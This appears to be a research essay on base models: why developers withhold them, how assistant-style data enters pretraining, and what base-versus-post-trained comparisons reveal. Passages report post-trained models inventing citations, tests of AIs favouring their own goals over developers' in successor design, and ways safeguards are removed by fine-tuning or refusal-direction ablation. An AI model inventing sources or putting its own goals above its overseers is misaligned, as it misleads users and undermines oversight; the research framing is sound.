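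Some requests for base models went unanswered, including *Are we gonna get the base model for finetuning?*, in which rombodawg asked Mistral AI for the base of Mistral Large in 2024. The company did publish a base for Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, so not replying doesn't always mean that a company has decided against releasing base models. When companies do reply, their answers may be incomplete, since an employee on a discussion page is unlikely to mention lawsuits or competitors.

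### Low demand

People download base models far less often than assistants. In May 2026, Moonshot AI's list of models on Hugging Face showed these monthly downloads for the Kimi K2 family, along with the number of users who had clicked "like":

| Model | Downloads | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Base | 9,900 | 302 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 823,000 | 2,360 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | 1,380,000 | 711 |
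| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 156,000 | 1,700 |

Kimi-K2-Instruct had 83 times as many downloads as the base model, which accounted for 0.4% of the four models' total. If Moonshot saw similar numbers in late 2025, it may have concluded that a K2.5 base model wasn't worth publishing.

However, the number of downloads is a poor guide to the number of users. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) count every request for a model's files as a download, including requests from software. They warn that bots and automated tests inflate the totals, while a company that copies a model once and serves it from its own computers may count as a single download. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models, gives the example of OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads it automatically during testing.

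Such automatic downloads probably favour assistants, because services that run them may fetch the files repeatedly, while a laboratory training a base model needs only one copy. The gap is much smaller for likes, which people have to click themselves. Kimi-K2-Instruct has about eight times as many as the base.

One download of a base model can also lead to a derived model that thousands of people use. To match the downloads of Kimi-K2-Instruct, each download of Kimi-K2-Base would have to lead to an average of 83 downloads of derived models. That is unlikely for a model with a trillion parameters, which few organisations can afford to train. It is more plausible for small models, and Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads.

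The available data can't show how often this happens. On Hugging Face, "base model" means whichever model a developer started from, even if it was already post-trained. Using this label, Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derived models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. This is good evidence that developers like to adapt Qwen models, but it doesn't show how many of them started from a true base.

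The choice of method can reverse the result. For some of its analyses, *Economies of Open Intelligence* traces each derived model back to its earliest listed ancestor and credits that ancestor with the derived model's downloads. If the page for Kimi-K2-Instruct listed Kimi-K2-Base as its parent, this method would credit all 823,000 of the assistant's downloads to the base model.

Low demand is therefore a reasonable explanation for withholding the largest base models. It is less convincing for Qwen3-32B, because requests for the base model were the most popular threads on its discussion page.

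### Commercial advantage

A base model is expensive to make, and a company can build several products on it. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects that Z.ai had made both GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 by post-training the GLM-4.5 base further. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 later scored much higher than GLM-5.2, which shares its base. A competitor that could download the base could try to make similar improvements.

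A user of open models can become a competitor, as Arcee did. The company used to post-train other developers' models for customers. It then began to pretrain its own and, according to Atkins, used Z.ai's published GLM-4.5 base as a performance target for Trinity Large. The effort cost $20 million and produced four models in six months. Z.ai had thus given a future rival a model to measure itself against, although published test scores might have worked almost as well.

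A company may also withhold a base model to hide what its training data contained. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, says that private companies avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. That claim is about data and methods rather than weights, but a base model continues documents in the style of its training text, so publishing one might make it easier to find out what the developer used.

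Alderson argues in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that training a smaller model on the outputs of the best closed ones still requires a strong base model to start from. Some people hope this kind of training would let others keep up if the leading companies stopped publishing weights. If Alderson is right, a base is valuable to competitors even when they have plenty of answers from the finished assistant. Alderson is an outside commentator, though, and doesn't discuss why companies publish an assistant without its base.

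None of the developers that answered requests on Hugging Face mentioned competition. Withholding the base model also gives a company limited protection if it publishes the post-trained weights, because competitors can train those further. DeepSeek, which competes directly with Moonshot and Z.ai, published the base model of its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro, so it evidently considered the commercial risk acceptable.

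### Risk of misuse or embarrassment

Post-training usually teaches a model to decline certain requests. A base model has had no such training, so it may continue a racist forum post or a set of dangerous instructions as readily as it would a recipe. Microsoft's remark about "unwanted things" could refer to the risk that the model helps somebody do harm, or to the risk that it produces offensive text that people associate with the company.

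Harm is a weaker reason to withhold a base model when the company has already published the assistant's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. They report that developers have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that even training on harmless data can weaken them. OpenAI accepts much of this in its model card for gpt-oss, warning that determined attackers could train away the refusals and that the company could not then revoke access. It still published the assistant's weights, but did not publish the base model's.

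A defender of withholding can reply that safeguards are useful even if they only slow people down. Casper and colleagues themselves say the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. A base model has no refusals to remove, so people who want to misuse it can skip that step.

But someone who wants help with a harmful task needs a model that follows instructions, and base models don't do this reliably. Some dangerous abilities also grow during post-training, as the ability to exploit security flaws did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Publishing a base model alongside an assistant therefore probably adds little to the risk of misuse.

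The risk of embarrassment is harder to dismiss. If an assistant produces something vile after a stranger has removed its safeguards, the company can blame the stranger, but it has no such excuse if its own unmodified base model produces the same text. Google, DeepSeek and Mistral evidently accept this risk, since they publish base models. A more cautious company could try a staged release, which Casper and colleagues recommend studying, by giving the base model to a limited group before publishing it.

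### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can also build some protection into the base model. EleutherAI, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, did this by removing text about a dangerous subject before pretraining, on the theory that a model can't reveal what it never learned. The test case was knowledge related to biological weapons.

The simplest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. This removed roughly a tenth of the data, much of it harmless. A more careful version passed those documents to a small classifier, which could approve them. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

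EleutherAI then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in how their data had been filtered, so the researchers could attribute any difference in knowledge to the filter. Using the simple filter for the main stage of pretraining and the careful one for the last 50 billion tokens worked best. The resulting model did little better than random guessing on a multiple-choice test of about 1,200 questions on the subject, and it lost no notable amount of unrelated knowledge.

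The protection also survived substantial further training. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens of papers about the filtered subject, the filtered models learned some of the material but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. By contrast, existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining broke down even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text.

Filtering gives less protection if the model can search for information. When the researchers included the relevant passage with each question, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. The models were small by current standards, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn from fewer examples, would need more thorough filtering. They also cite work in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss.

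According to their review, filtering works best for whole fields of science and engineering and poorly for simple tendencies such as toxicity. Nobody yet knows how well it could separate offensive hacking from defensive security work. A filtered base model could therefore reduce some risks of misuse but would do little about the "unwanted things" that worried Microsoft. Developers also have to filter the data before pretraining, so filtering can't help a company decide whether to release a base model it has already trained.

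### Cost of support

No developer has publicly given the work of supporting users as a reason for withholding a base model, but users do ask questions about the ones that are published. On Qwen's page for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a user asked whether the model had really had no assistant training. The page describes the model as "pre-trained only", but its summary lists both pretraining and post-training. The user named eight kinds of training that might have affected the model, including instruction tuning, safety alignment and mid-training on chat data.

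The developer asked only for a general answer, but even that would require Qwen to describe part of its training recipe, which it may consider a trade secret. A company can avoid such questions by not publishing a base. The technical work of supporting a base is a smaller burden, since the base normally has the same architecture as the assistant and runs on the same software. Support work might discourage a small team, but it is unlikely to stop a company that already maintains dozens of models.

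### Pipelines without a clean base

Some developers may have no base model to release. In the thread about Phi-4, one user, who didn't work for Microsoft, guessed that "there is no real base model", because the model had learned from so much synthetic data that even a version without reinforcement learning would behave like an assistant. Microsoft's reply referred to a model that "is not post trained", which suggests that a base did exist.

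Other companies have mentioned base models that they never published. In *No base model*, a thread by ricardo-rei asking for the base of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, another user quoted Qwen's statement that this base outperformed Qwen3-32B-Base at a tenth of the training cost. Qwen had therefore compared two base models without publishing either. Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base likewise implies that it kept that base model.

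More plausibly, a base model exists but already contains some assistant-style training, since, according to VentureBeat, developers typically add instruction data in the second and third phases of pretraining.

This needn't prevent a release, because a developer can publish an earlier checkpoint, as Arcee AI did with Trinity Large. The standard base model was trained on 17 trillion tokens. TrueBase is a checkpoint taken from the same run at 10 trillion tokens, before the learning rate fell and before any instruction data was added. Users who choose TrueBase get a cleaner starting point but give up the last seven trillion tokens of training.

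### Why some developers publish base models

Ant Group, the Chinese technology company behind the Ling models, released base models after a user asked for them on the page for Ling-3.0-tiny, according to 智东西's news report *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* ["Developers wanted a base model, and Ant really gave them one..."] (2026). The user wrote that the model's small size suited researchers with little money who wanted to experiment with reinforcement learning, and that the community needed a model it could still shape more than it needed a finished assistant.

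On 20 August 2026, nine days after publishing Ling-3.0-tiny, Ant released six base checkpoints, three for that model (7.9 billion parameters) and three for Ling-3.0-flash (124 billion). Each set includes a checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage, one from after mid-training, and the final base model.

Ant made the final base by averaging checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate. Suppose training starts from weights θ₀ and changes them by Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on between checkpoints. If the developer averages n checkpoints with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to one, the result is

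θ = θ₀ + Σ (wᵢ + … + wₙ) Δᵢ

When four checkpoints are averaged with equal weight, the first change counts in full because every checkpoint includes it. The next three changes count for 75%, 50% and 25% because fewer checkpoints include them. Later training therefore has less and less effect, much as it would if the learning rate had fallen, although the results aren't identical.

The method helps people who want to continue training, because they can start from a checkpoint whose learning rate has never dropped and do their own averaging at the end. But they can't try other averages of Ant's original run, because Ant published only one mid-trained checkpoint for each model.

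Ant suggested using the base models for further pretraining, post-training, university teaching and research on model behaviour. It warned against offering them to the public as chat services without post-training, or using them where safety is critical without further alignment and evaluation. As a simple alternative to Microsoft's approach, Ant acknowledges the risk of unwanted output and leaves the next developer to deal with it.

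The user's request may have affected the timing of the release more than the decision to release, since Ant has also published base versions of its Ling-2.6 models. Demand may not have been large either, as Hugging Face has listed only 527 downloads in a month for Ling-3.0-tiny-base. But a company can benefit from a base model that few people download. In Ant's own tests, the tiny base scored 79% on the programming benchmark HumanEval-Plus, against 52% for the slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and such a result may attract developers who are choosing a model to build on.

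Arcee describes its standard base on the *Trinity-Large-Base* page as a foundation for research and fine-tuning. VentureBeat reports a more specific use for TrueBase: companies in heavily regulated industries could examine what a model learned before post-training obscured it, then train in their own rules. Atkins told VentureBeat that TrueBase was already "one of the best performing base models in the world", though Arcee has an interest in promoting its own model. Arcee earned money from adapting models for customers before it began to pretrain its own, so a free base could also bring it paid work.

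The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has a different motive. It says that "open weights alone aren't enough" and that researchers also need the data and code. In November 2026, it announced Olmicro, a set of five small models that share an architecture and a training recipe, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 explained in the announcement that researchers often get only a model's final weights, which don't show how its abilities developed. It is releasing Olmicro checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can continue training from any of them with a different recipe.

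Ai2 also wants people to build on its larger models. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, wrote in the Interconnects post *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models* that he hoped the community would take Olmo 3 32B Base "in many directions". He pointed out that a model of that size fits on a single powerful graphics processor and even on many laptops.

Arcee and Ai2 both benefit when other people train their models further, Arcee because it sells such work and Ai2 because its purpose is research. A company that earns money by running its own assistant has less to gain from publishing a base model, which may be partly why several large developers have stopped. However, DeepSeek also sells access to its assistants and has continued to publish base models.

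## Are today's base models free of the assistant persona?

Most of today's base models probably aren't free of the assistant persona. The label "base" means that the developer stopped before post-training, but it doesn't indicate what text the model learned from. If the pretraining text includes conversations with ChatGPT, the model learns to predict text in ChatGPT's style. Anyone who compares the base model with the finished assistant to find out what post-training added will miss whatever the base model had already learned about assistants.

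### How the assistant enters before post-training

Developers have the least control over chatbot transcripts on the web. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people have posted its answers on forums, blogs and code-sharing sites, and the programs that collect pretraining text copy these pages too. A developer could leave out everything written after that date, but then the training data would not cover recent events. Filters can't reliably detect chatbot answers posted without a label.

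Developers also use post-trained models to write pretraining text. In rephrasing, for example, a model rewrites a web page more clearly or in another form. The result has the page's facts in the assistant's wording, so a new model trained on it can pick up an assistant's style even though the text contains no user or request.

The assistant persona enters a base model most directly when the developer mixes instruction data (requests with good answers) into mid-training, the last part of pretraining. These can be the same examples that another developer would use for SFT, but the pretraining loss normally counts the user's words as well as the answers. Little other text follows these examples in training, so they may affect the base model strongly.

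### Trinity Large

Arcee's Trinity Large shows how hard it is to avoid all three. Arcee trained the standard Base in phases of 10, 4 and 3 trillion tokens and saved TrueBase after the first phase, before annealing or any instruction data. Arcee says that most "base" releases have some instruction data in them. It gives no count, and it has an interest in saying so because this is what makes TrueBase unusual. But the claim fits what other developers have disclosed, including the instructions that Ettinger and colleagues put into Olmo 3's mid-training.

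TrueBase may still have been trained on a good deal of model-written text. DatologyAI, which prepared the data, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, covering web text, code, mathematics, reasoning and several languages. Arcee doesn't say how it divided them among the training phases. The last two phases total only 7 trillion tokens, so if Arcee used every synthetic token once, more than a trillion of them went into the first phase. That would be over a tenth of TrueBase's training text. If Arcee spread the synthetic text evenly across the phases, the share would be nearly half.

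Much of this text was rephrased from existing documents, which makes it less worrying than chat transcripts. A model doesn't learn to decline requests or call itself an AI from a rewritten encyclopedia article, but it could learn a tidy, explanatory tone. A researcher who found that tone in TrueBase couldn't tell whether it came from textbooks or from the model that did the rewriting.

TrueBase, the cleaner checkpoint, also has practical drawbacks. According to Arcee AI's model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, it handles only 8,192 tokens at a time, because Arcee extended the context later, and it may behave in "raw or unstable" ways. Comparing TrueBase with Base can show what changed during the last 7 trillion tokens of training, but not whether the instruction data, the annealing or the extra text caused the changes. Ant's Ling-3.0 checkpoints from before and after mid-training allow a similar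 comparison, with the same limitation.

### Base models that refuse requests

Some base models refuse harmful requests, a recognisable habit of the assistant that many people assumed models learned only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to each of three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They always took the most likely next token, and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't simply failing to answer.

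The researchers formatted each request as a dialogue. Qwen's base model worked well with the chat template of its post-trained version. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense, so the researchers changed the template slightly and labelled the speaker "assistant". For LLaMA, they removed a system prompt that described a helpful and polite AI, because it would have guided the model's behaviour.

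To find the mechanism, they computed a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on 32 harmful requests and on 32 harmless ones. Adding this direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, but also made them refuse harmless ones. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction from the base model's activations almost eliminated refusals. This also worked with directions from the chat models, so post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these two base models already had.

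LLaMA 1 is the most useful of the three for judging contamination, because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT existed. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. Steering the base model often produced what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model responds that it doesn't understand or can't help.

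A refusal is weak evidence that a base model has learned from chatbots, because human assistants also turn down criminal requests, and a model that continues a line labelled "assistant" may predict that they will. In the discussion below the article, a co-author reported that Pythia 12B, whose training text also predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests. With the system prompt about a helpful and polite AI, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were incompetent. The refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt, and Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact figures.

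The wording of the refusals is better evidence. Qwen's and Gemma's base models often refused in the style of a chat model, but LLaMA 1's did not. ChatGPT text on the web could explain this, but commenters pointed to other causes, and three models aren't enough to separate the explanations. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, says its pretraining data included synthetic text and "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, which might leave the model with fewer examples of people complying with harmful requests. LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model, and its answers were sometimes poor in general.

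### What developers disclose about pretraining

Kissane and colleagues could treat LLaMA 1 as a model from before ChatGPT only because Meta had described where its training text came from. Users of newer base models often have to ask what the training data contained. One developer asked on Qwen's page about Qwen3.5-9B-Base, because they wanted to continue its pretraining and then apply a new post-training recipe. They could accept raw code, papers and web pages in the data, but instruction or chat data would make it impossible to tell which behaviour came from the new recipe. As of July 2026, the thread had no reply.

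The files don't settle the matter either. The sample code on the page wraps a user's message in a chat template before sending it to the base model, so the template comes with the download. But a developer can include a template without training the model on it.

A wider audit suggests that this lack of information is normal. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documentation of 41 base models or groups of models from 17 families. It applied 24 yes-or-no criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an established scheme for rating developers' disclosures, and counted only information about pretraining.

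| Criterion | Open-weight (27) | Open source (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Stages of training | 27 | 14 |
| Size of the data | 23 | 14 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 | 14 |
| Mix of subjects or sources | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the data | 0 | 14 |
| Overlap with test questions | 0 | 0 |

The open-weight entries met an average of 5.2 of the 24 criteria, and the open-source entries met 16.1. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because Islam and Zaman sorted the entries by the availability of data and code. The criterion on acquiring data matters most here because it covers whether the developer used models to generate text. Only five of the 27 open-weight entries met it. All 27 listed their training stages, so a reader can usually learn that a late stage took place but not how much of its text came from an assistant.

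Newer models are not better documented. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same model family, the documentation score fell eleven times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. Meta listed the seven sources of LLaMA 1's training data and the share from each, such as 67% from the web archive Common Crawl. For Llama 3.1, it gave only broad categories, such as general knowledge and code. DeepSeek still publishes large base models, but its score fell from 6 for its earliest models to 3 for V4-Flash.

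A low score doesn't prove that a developer used instruction data, or that it disclosed nothing useful. The criteria are strict. Llama 3.1, for example, got no credit for reporting its computing budget because Meta didn't explain how it measured the figure. The audit also covers only a selection of models, and ChatGPT proposed the scores before both researchers checked them. Still, the pattern is clear enough that users shouldn't assume a base model is free of instruction data just because its documentation doesn't mention any.

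### When random rewards improve a base model

Unknown earlier training can mislead researchers even when they aren't studying personality. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning but assigned rewards at random instead of using a program to check the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, still gained 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 test, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

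Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain must come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues point to how GRPO, the training method they used, limits changes in a token's probability. GRPO stops rewarding an increase once the ratio of the new probability to the old one exceeds 1 + ε, and stops penalising a decrease once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. If ε is 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise to 0.024 or fall to 0.016 before these limits apply. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only decreases are limited. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely behaviour even likelier.

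One such behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math was writing a solution as code without running it. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to more than 90% during training with spurious rewards. If the model solves problems better by writing code, random rewards will raise its score.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) proposed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had instead seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. On a test published after the model's release, its completion rate fell to zero. In training on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable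 gain.

They also found that part of the apparent improvement came from the prompt format. The official chat template greatly lowered the Qwen base models' scores, so a model could improve just by adapting to it. Wu and colleagues assume that the base models had not been trained on any chat template, but Kissane and colleagues had found that an earlier Qwen base model handled its template easily. Both may be right about their own models, but outsiders can't check without a description of the training data.

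A third explanation is that training does less damage to stronger models when it happens to reward a wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

A newer experiment shows how much mid-training can matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, using newly generated arithmetic problems. At the end of the main pretraining stage, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Training with correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average, and training with random rewards raised it by 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, about 0.13% of the earlier total, the model solved 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points. A developer could publish either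 checkpoint as a base model.

The second average comes mostly from four of eight runs, which reached between 59% and 78%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three checkpoints. So mid-training made large gains possible but not reliable. Memorised test questions can't fully explain the gains, because the problems were new.

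Another result suggests that the model had learned to respond to instructions. Mao and colleagues replaced the problems used in training with random tokens but kept the sentence that asked the model to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning. In the best run, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed that sentence as well, no run scored above 23%. The instruction alone was evidently enough to bring out behaviour that training could strengthen. Mao and colleagues didn't test which part of the mid-training data was responsible.

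Researchers who apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, often want to know what the reinforcement learning contributes. With Qwen2.5-Math, they could easily credit their reward for an ability the model had acquired before that training began. Shao and colleagues recommend testing reinforcement learning methods on several model families.

### Putting good AI behaviour into pretraining

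Some researchers now deliberately add text about assistants to pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves badly because it has read about AIs that behave badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training. One used ordinary data, and another used data with most text about AI filtered out. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, including invented news stories, research papers and film summaries. These documents described AIs acting badly for one model and acting well for the other.

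To measure the effect, they told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it questions that each described a situation with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, had no matching documents.

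| Base model | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Each matched question had on average about 2,800 documents about an AI making the good choice, so a low rate on those questions alone could have been little more than memorisation. The low rate on the textbook questions makes that explanation less likely. The evidence that stories about bad AIs do harm is weaker, because adding more of them raised the rate by only six points, and not at all on the textbook questions.

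Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary data still made the bad choice in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about good AIs. Surprisingly, the model trained on more text about bad AIs also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary data. Learning more about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training, but this is a conjecture.

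Adding the documents late worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, a model that saw them only in the last 1% of its base training made the bad choice in 15.2% of cases, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw them from the start. The late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text. A developer could therefore add such behaviour to an existing base model with little extra training and still call the result a base model.

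These experiments tested choices between two written options, which are very different from an agent's conduct over a long task, and the researchers trained only one model for each condition. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four points. The method also failed to prevent models from becoming broadly malicious after training on narrowly harmful data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tries a related approach to that problem at a larger scale. The researchers continued training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super 120B Base on documents which say that AIs may misbehave when a special marker is present but behave normally otherwise.

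### A persona from the first token

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* goes further by training the model on text in the assistant's voice throughout pretraining. The researchers wrote a constitution and chose about 10% of the pretraining documents, half of them harmful and half harmless by token count. At a random point in each document, they inserted a short first-person reflection, written by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and averaging 53 tokens, that judged the text up to that point by the constitution. A special token before the reflection marked the assistant as the speaker. They trained the new model on both the documents and the reflections. The reflections made up about 0.55% of the training text.

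The main experiment trained five models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model's training data included the reflections from the start, another's only in mid-training, and a third's at both times. The other two were trained without reflections, one on ordinary data and one on data with harmful documents filtered out. All five then went through the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant's replies expressed the same persona.

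The timing of the reflections affected some traits but not others. Models trained on the reflections from the start followed the constitution better. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training, they ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. They also chose risky actions 18 percentage points less often than the model trained on ordinary data. The model trained on the reflections only in mid-training showed no such improvement, but it resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the one trained on them from the start.

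This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that documents introduced late in training work nearly as well, but the two studies tested different things. Tice and colleagues trained on documents that closely resembled most of their test questions, whereas the dilemmas here required the models to apply general values to new situations. Late training may be enough to teach specific conduct but not to change a model's priorities. Size could matter too. Starting early rather than late reduced risky choices by only about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, compared with 19 points in the larger model.

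One test shows that the persona's values came from pretraining. The researchers removed all SFT examples that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model trained on the reflections from the start still cited those articles, at 21% of its usual rate on average. The model pretrained on ordinary data never cited them, because nothing in its training data mentioned them.

But the benefit in the moral dilemmas appeared only if the SFT replies matched the persona from pretraining. The researchers call this persona binding, and it proved fragile. Changing the chat template or removing the refusal direction destroyed the models' resistance to jailbreaks, although the early models kept their lead in values. Further training on chemistry texts raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in one of the original safety examples for every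 twenty chemistry examples prevented this. The study didn't include reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of post-training, and its models were tiny by current standards.

### What "base" would still mean

If such methods became normal, a base model would still have had no post-training and would still continue documents, but its developer would already have given it a character to play when a document calls for an assistant. Someone who downloads the model might not notice the persona, since in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* it had little effect on behaviour until SFT connected it to the assistant.

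That could mislead researchers. Someone who downloads such a model without knowing about the reflections might train it on ordinary-looking conversations and find that it now values truthfulness. They would naturally credit the conversations, but the same conversations had a different effect on the model trained on ordinary data. In terms of Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, the developer would have added one of the characters that post-training selects from.

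Researchers could still use a base model of this kind to see how much a particular round of post-training changed, but not to see what a model learns from human writing alone. For that, they need an earlier checkpoint or a matched model trained without the added text, and a statement of how much of the data came from other models. Both alignment projects have published matched sets of models, so this comparison is possible at small scale.

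Even a model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would have learned something about assistants. LLaMA 1's training data included text about secretaries, butlers and fictional robots, and the model refused about half of the harmful requests it was given when prompted to act as an assistant. It did not have the long, moralising style of a chatbot, and a developer who wants a base model without that style has to control the training data from the beginning.

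## What can researchers learn only by comparing with a base model?

Suppose a downloaded assistant invents references when users ask it for sources. Pretraining could be responsible, since the model has read millions of citations and can write convincing ones. Post-training could also be responsible, since raters tend to like answers that look well sourced. Tests of the assistant alone can't separate these explanations. To say that post-training caused the behaviour, a researcher has to know how often the same model would do it without post-training, and the base model gives the closest available answer:

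effect of post-training = rate in the post-trained model − rate in its own base

The two models share an architecture, a size and all of their pretraining, so none of these can explain the difference.

If one company's assistant invents fewer references than another's, the reason could be its size, its pretraining data or its post-training. Testing more assistants doesn't help, just as adding patients to a drug trial doesn't help if every patient takes the drug. As Naboulsi points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), closed models have no public base, so nobody can separate the effect of post-training from the other differences between models.

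Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows only the combined effect of all post-training. To find which stage caused a particular change, researchers need the checkpoints in between, which few developers publish.

### Invented citations

Naboulsi compared such checkpoints and registered the hypotheses before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third asked about well-known works, a third asked about real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct citation, so any citation offered was false. Twelve checkpoints answered every question: the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (with the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 post-training) and of OLMo 2 13B. Software looked up each citation in databases, and a language model with web search checked those that the databases couldn't confirm.

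The clearest result came from changing the prompt. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation.

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations raised the rate of invented citations by 39.5 points in the post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in the base models, a difference of 47.8 points. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. In the post-trained models, the rate of invented citations was 28 points higher with the request for citations than with the request for a long answer.

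OLMo 2's base model mostly ignored the request for citations, citing something in only 5% of its answers compared with 76% for the Instruct version, so the low rate in the base models isn't a sign of honesty. The base model of Qwen2.5 72B, added to the study later, behaved like an assistant, and its rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi doesn't know why, but assistant-style text in the model's pretraining data is one possibility. With this model and two others included, the difference between base and post-trained models was still 41.5 points.

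Most of the increase appeared at the SFT stage. Compared with the base models, the odds of an invented citation were about 10 times as high after SFT and 17 times as high after DPO, and did not rise further after that. Naboulsi had suspected reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. But the increase was not steepest for obscure works, where the incentive to invent a source should be strongest. Post-trained models may instead comply more readily with requests for sources, even when they have none to give.

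The exact rates are uncertain. When checked against one person's labels, only about 78% of the citations the system flagged as invented were actually invented. The difference between base and post-trained models is more reliable, since it appeared in all three subject areas and with both stricter and looser processing of the citations.

### Cooperation between copies

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of comparison in *COOPSHIFT* to study how models treat each other. They tested seven model families, each with a base model, an SFT version and a version with further preference or reward training, for a total of 21 checkpoints. Copies of each checkpoint played seven games for 200 rounds. In a public-goods game, for instance, each player can keep a point or put it into a shared pool. If a pool for three players grows by half and is then divided equally, each player gets 1.5 points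 when all three contribute, but a player who keeps the point while the others contribute gets 2.

The researchers let the models see either the last two rounds or the last forty. Averaged over the six games with two possible actions, the longer history lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 points after SFT and 10.9 points after the later training. The decline was larger after SFT than in the base models for six of the seven families. The difference between SFT and the later training was small enough that it could be chance.

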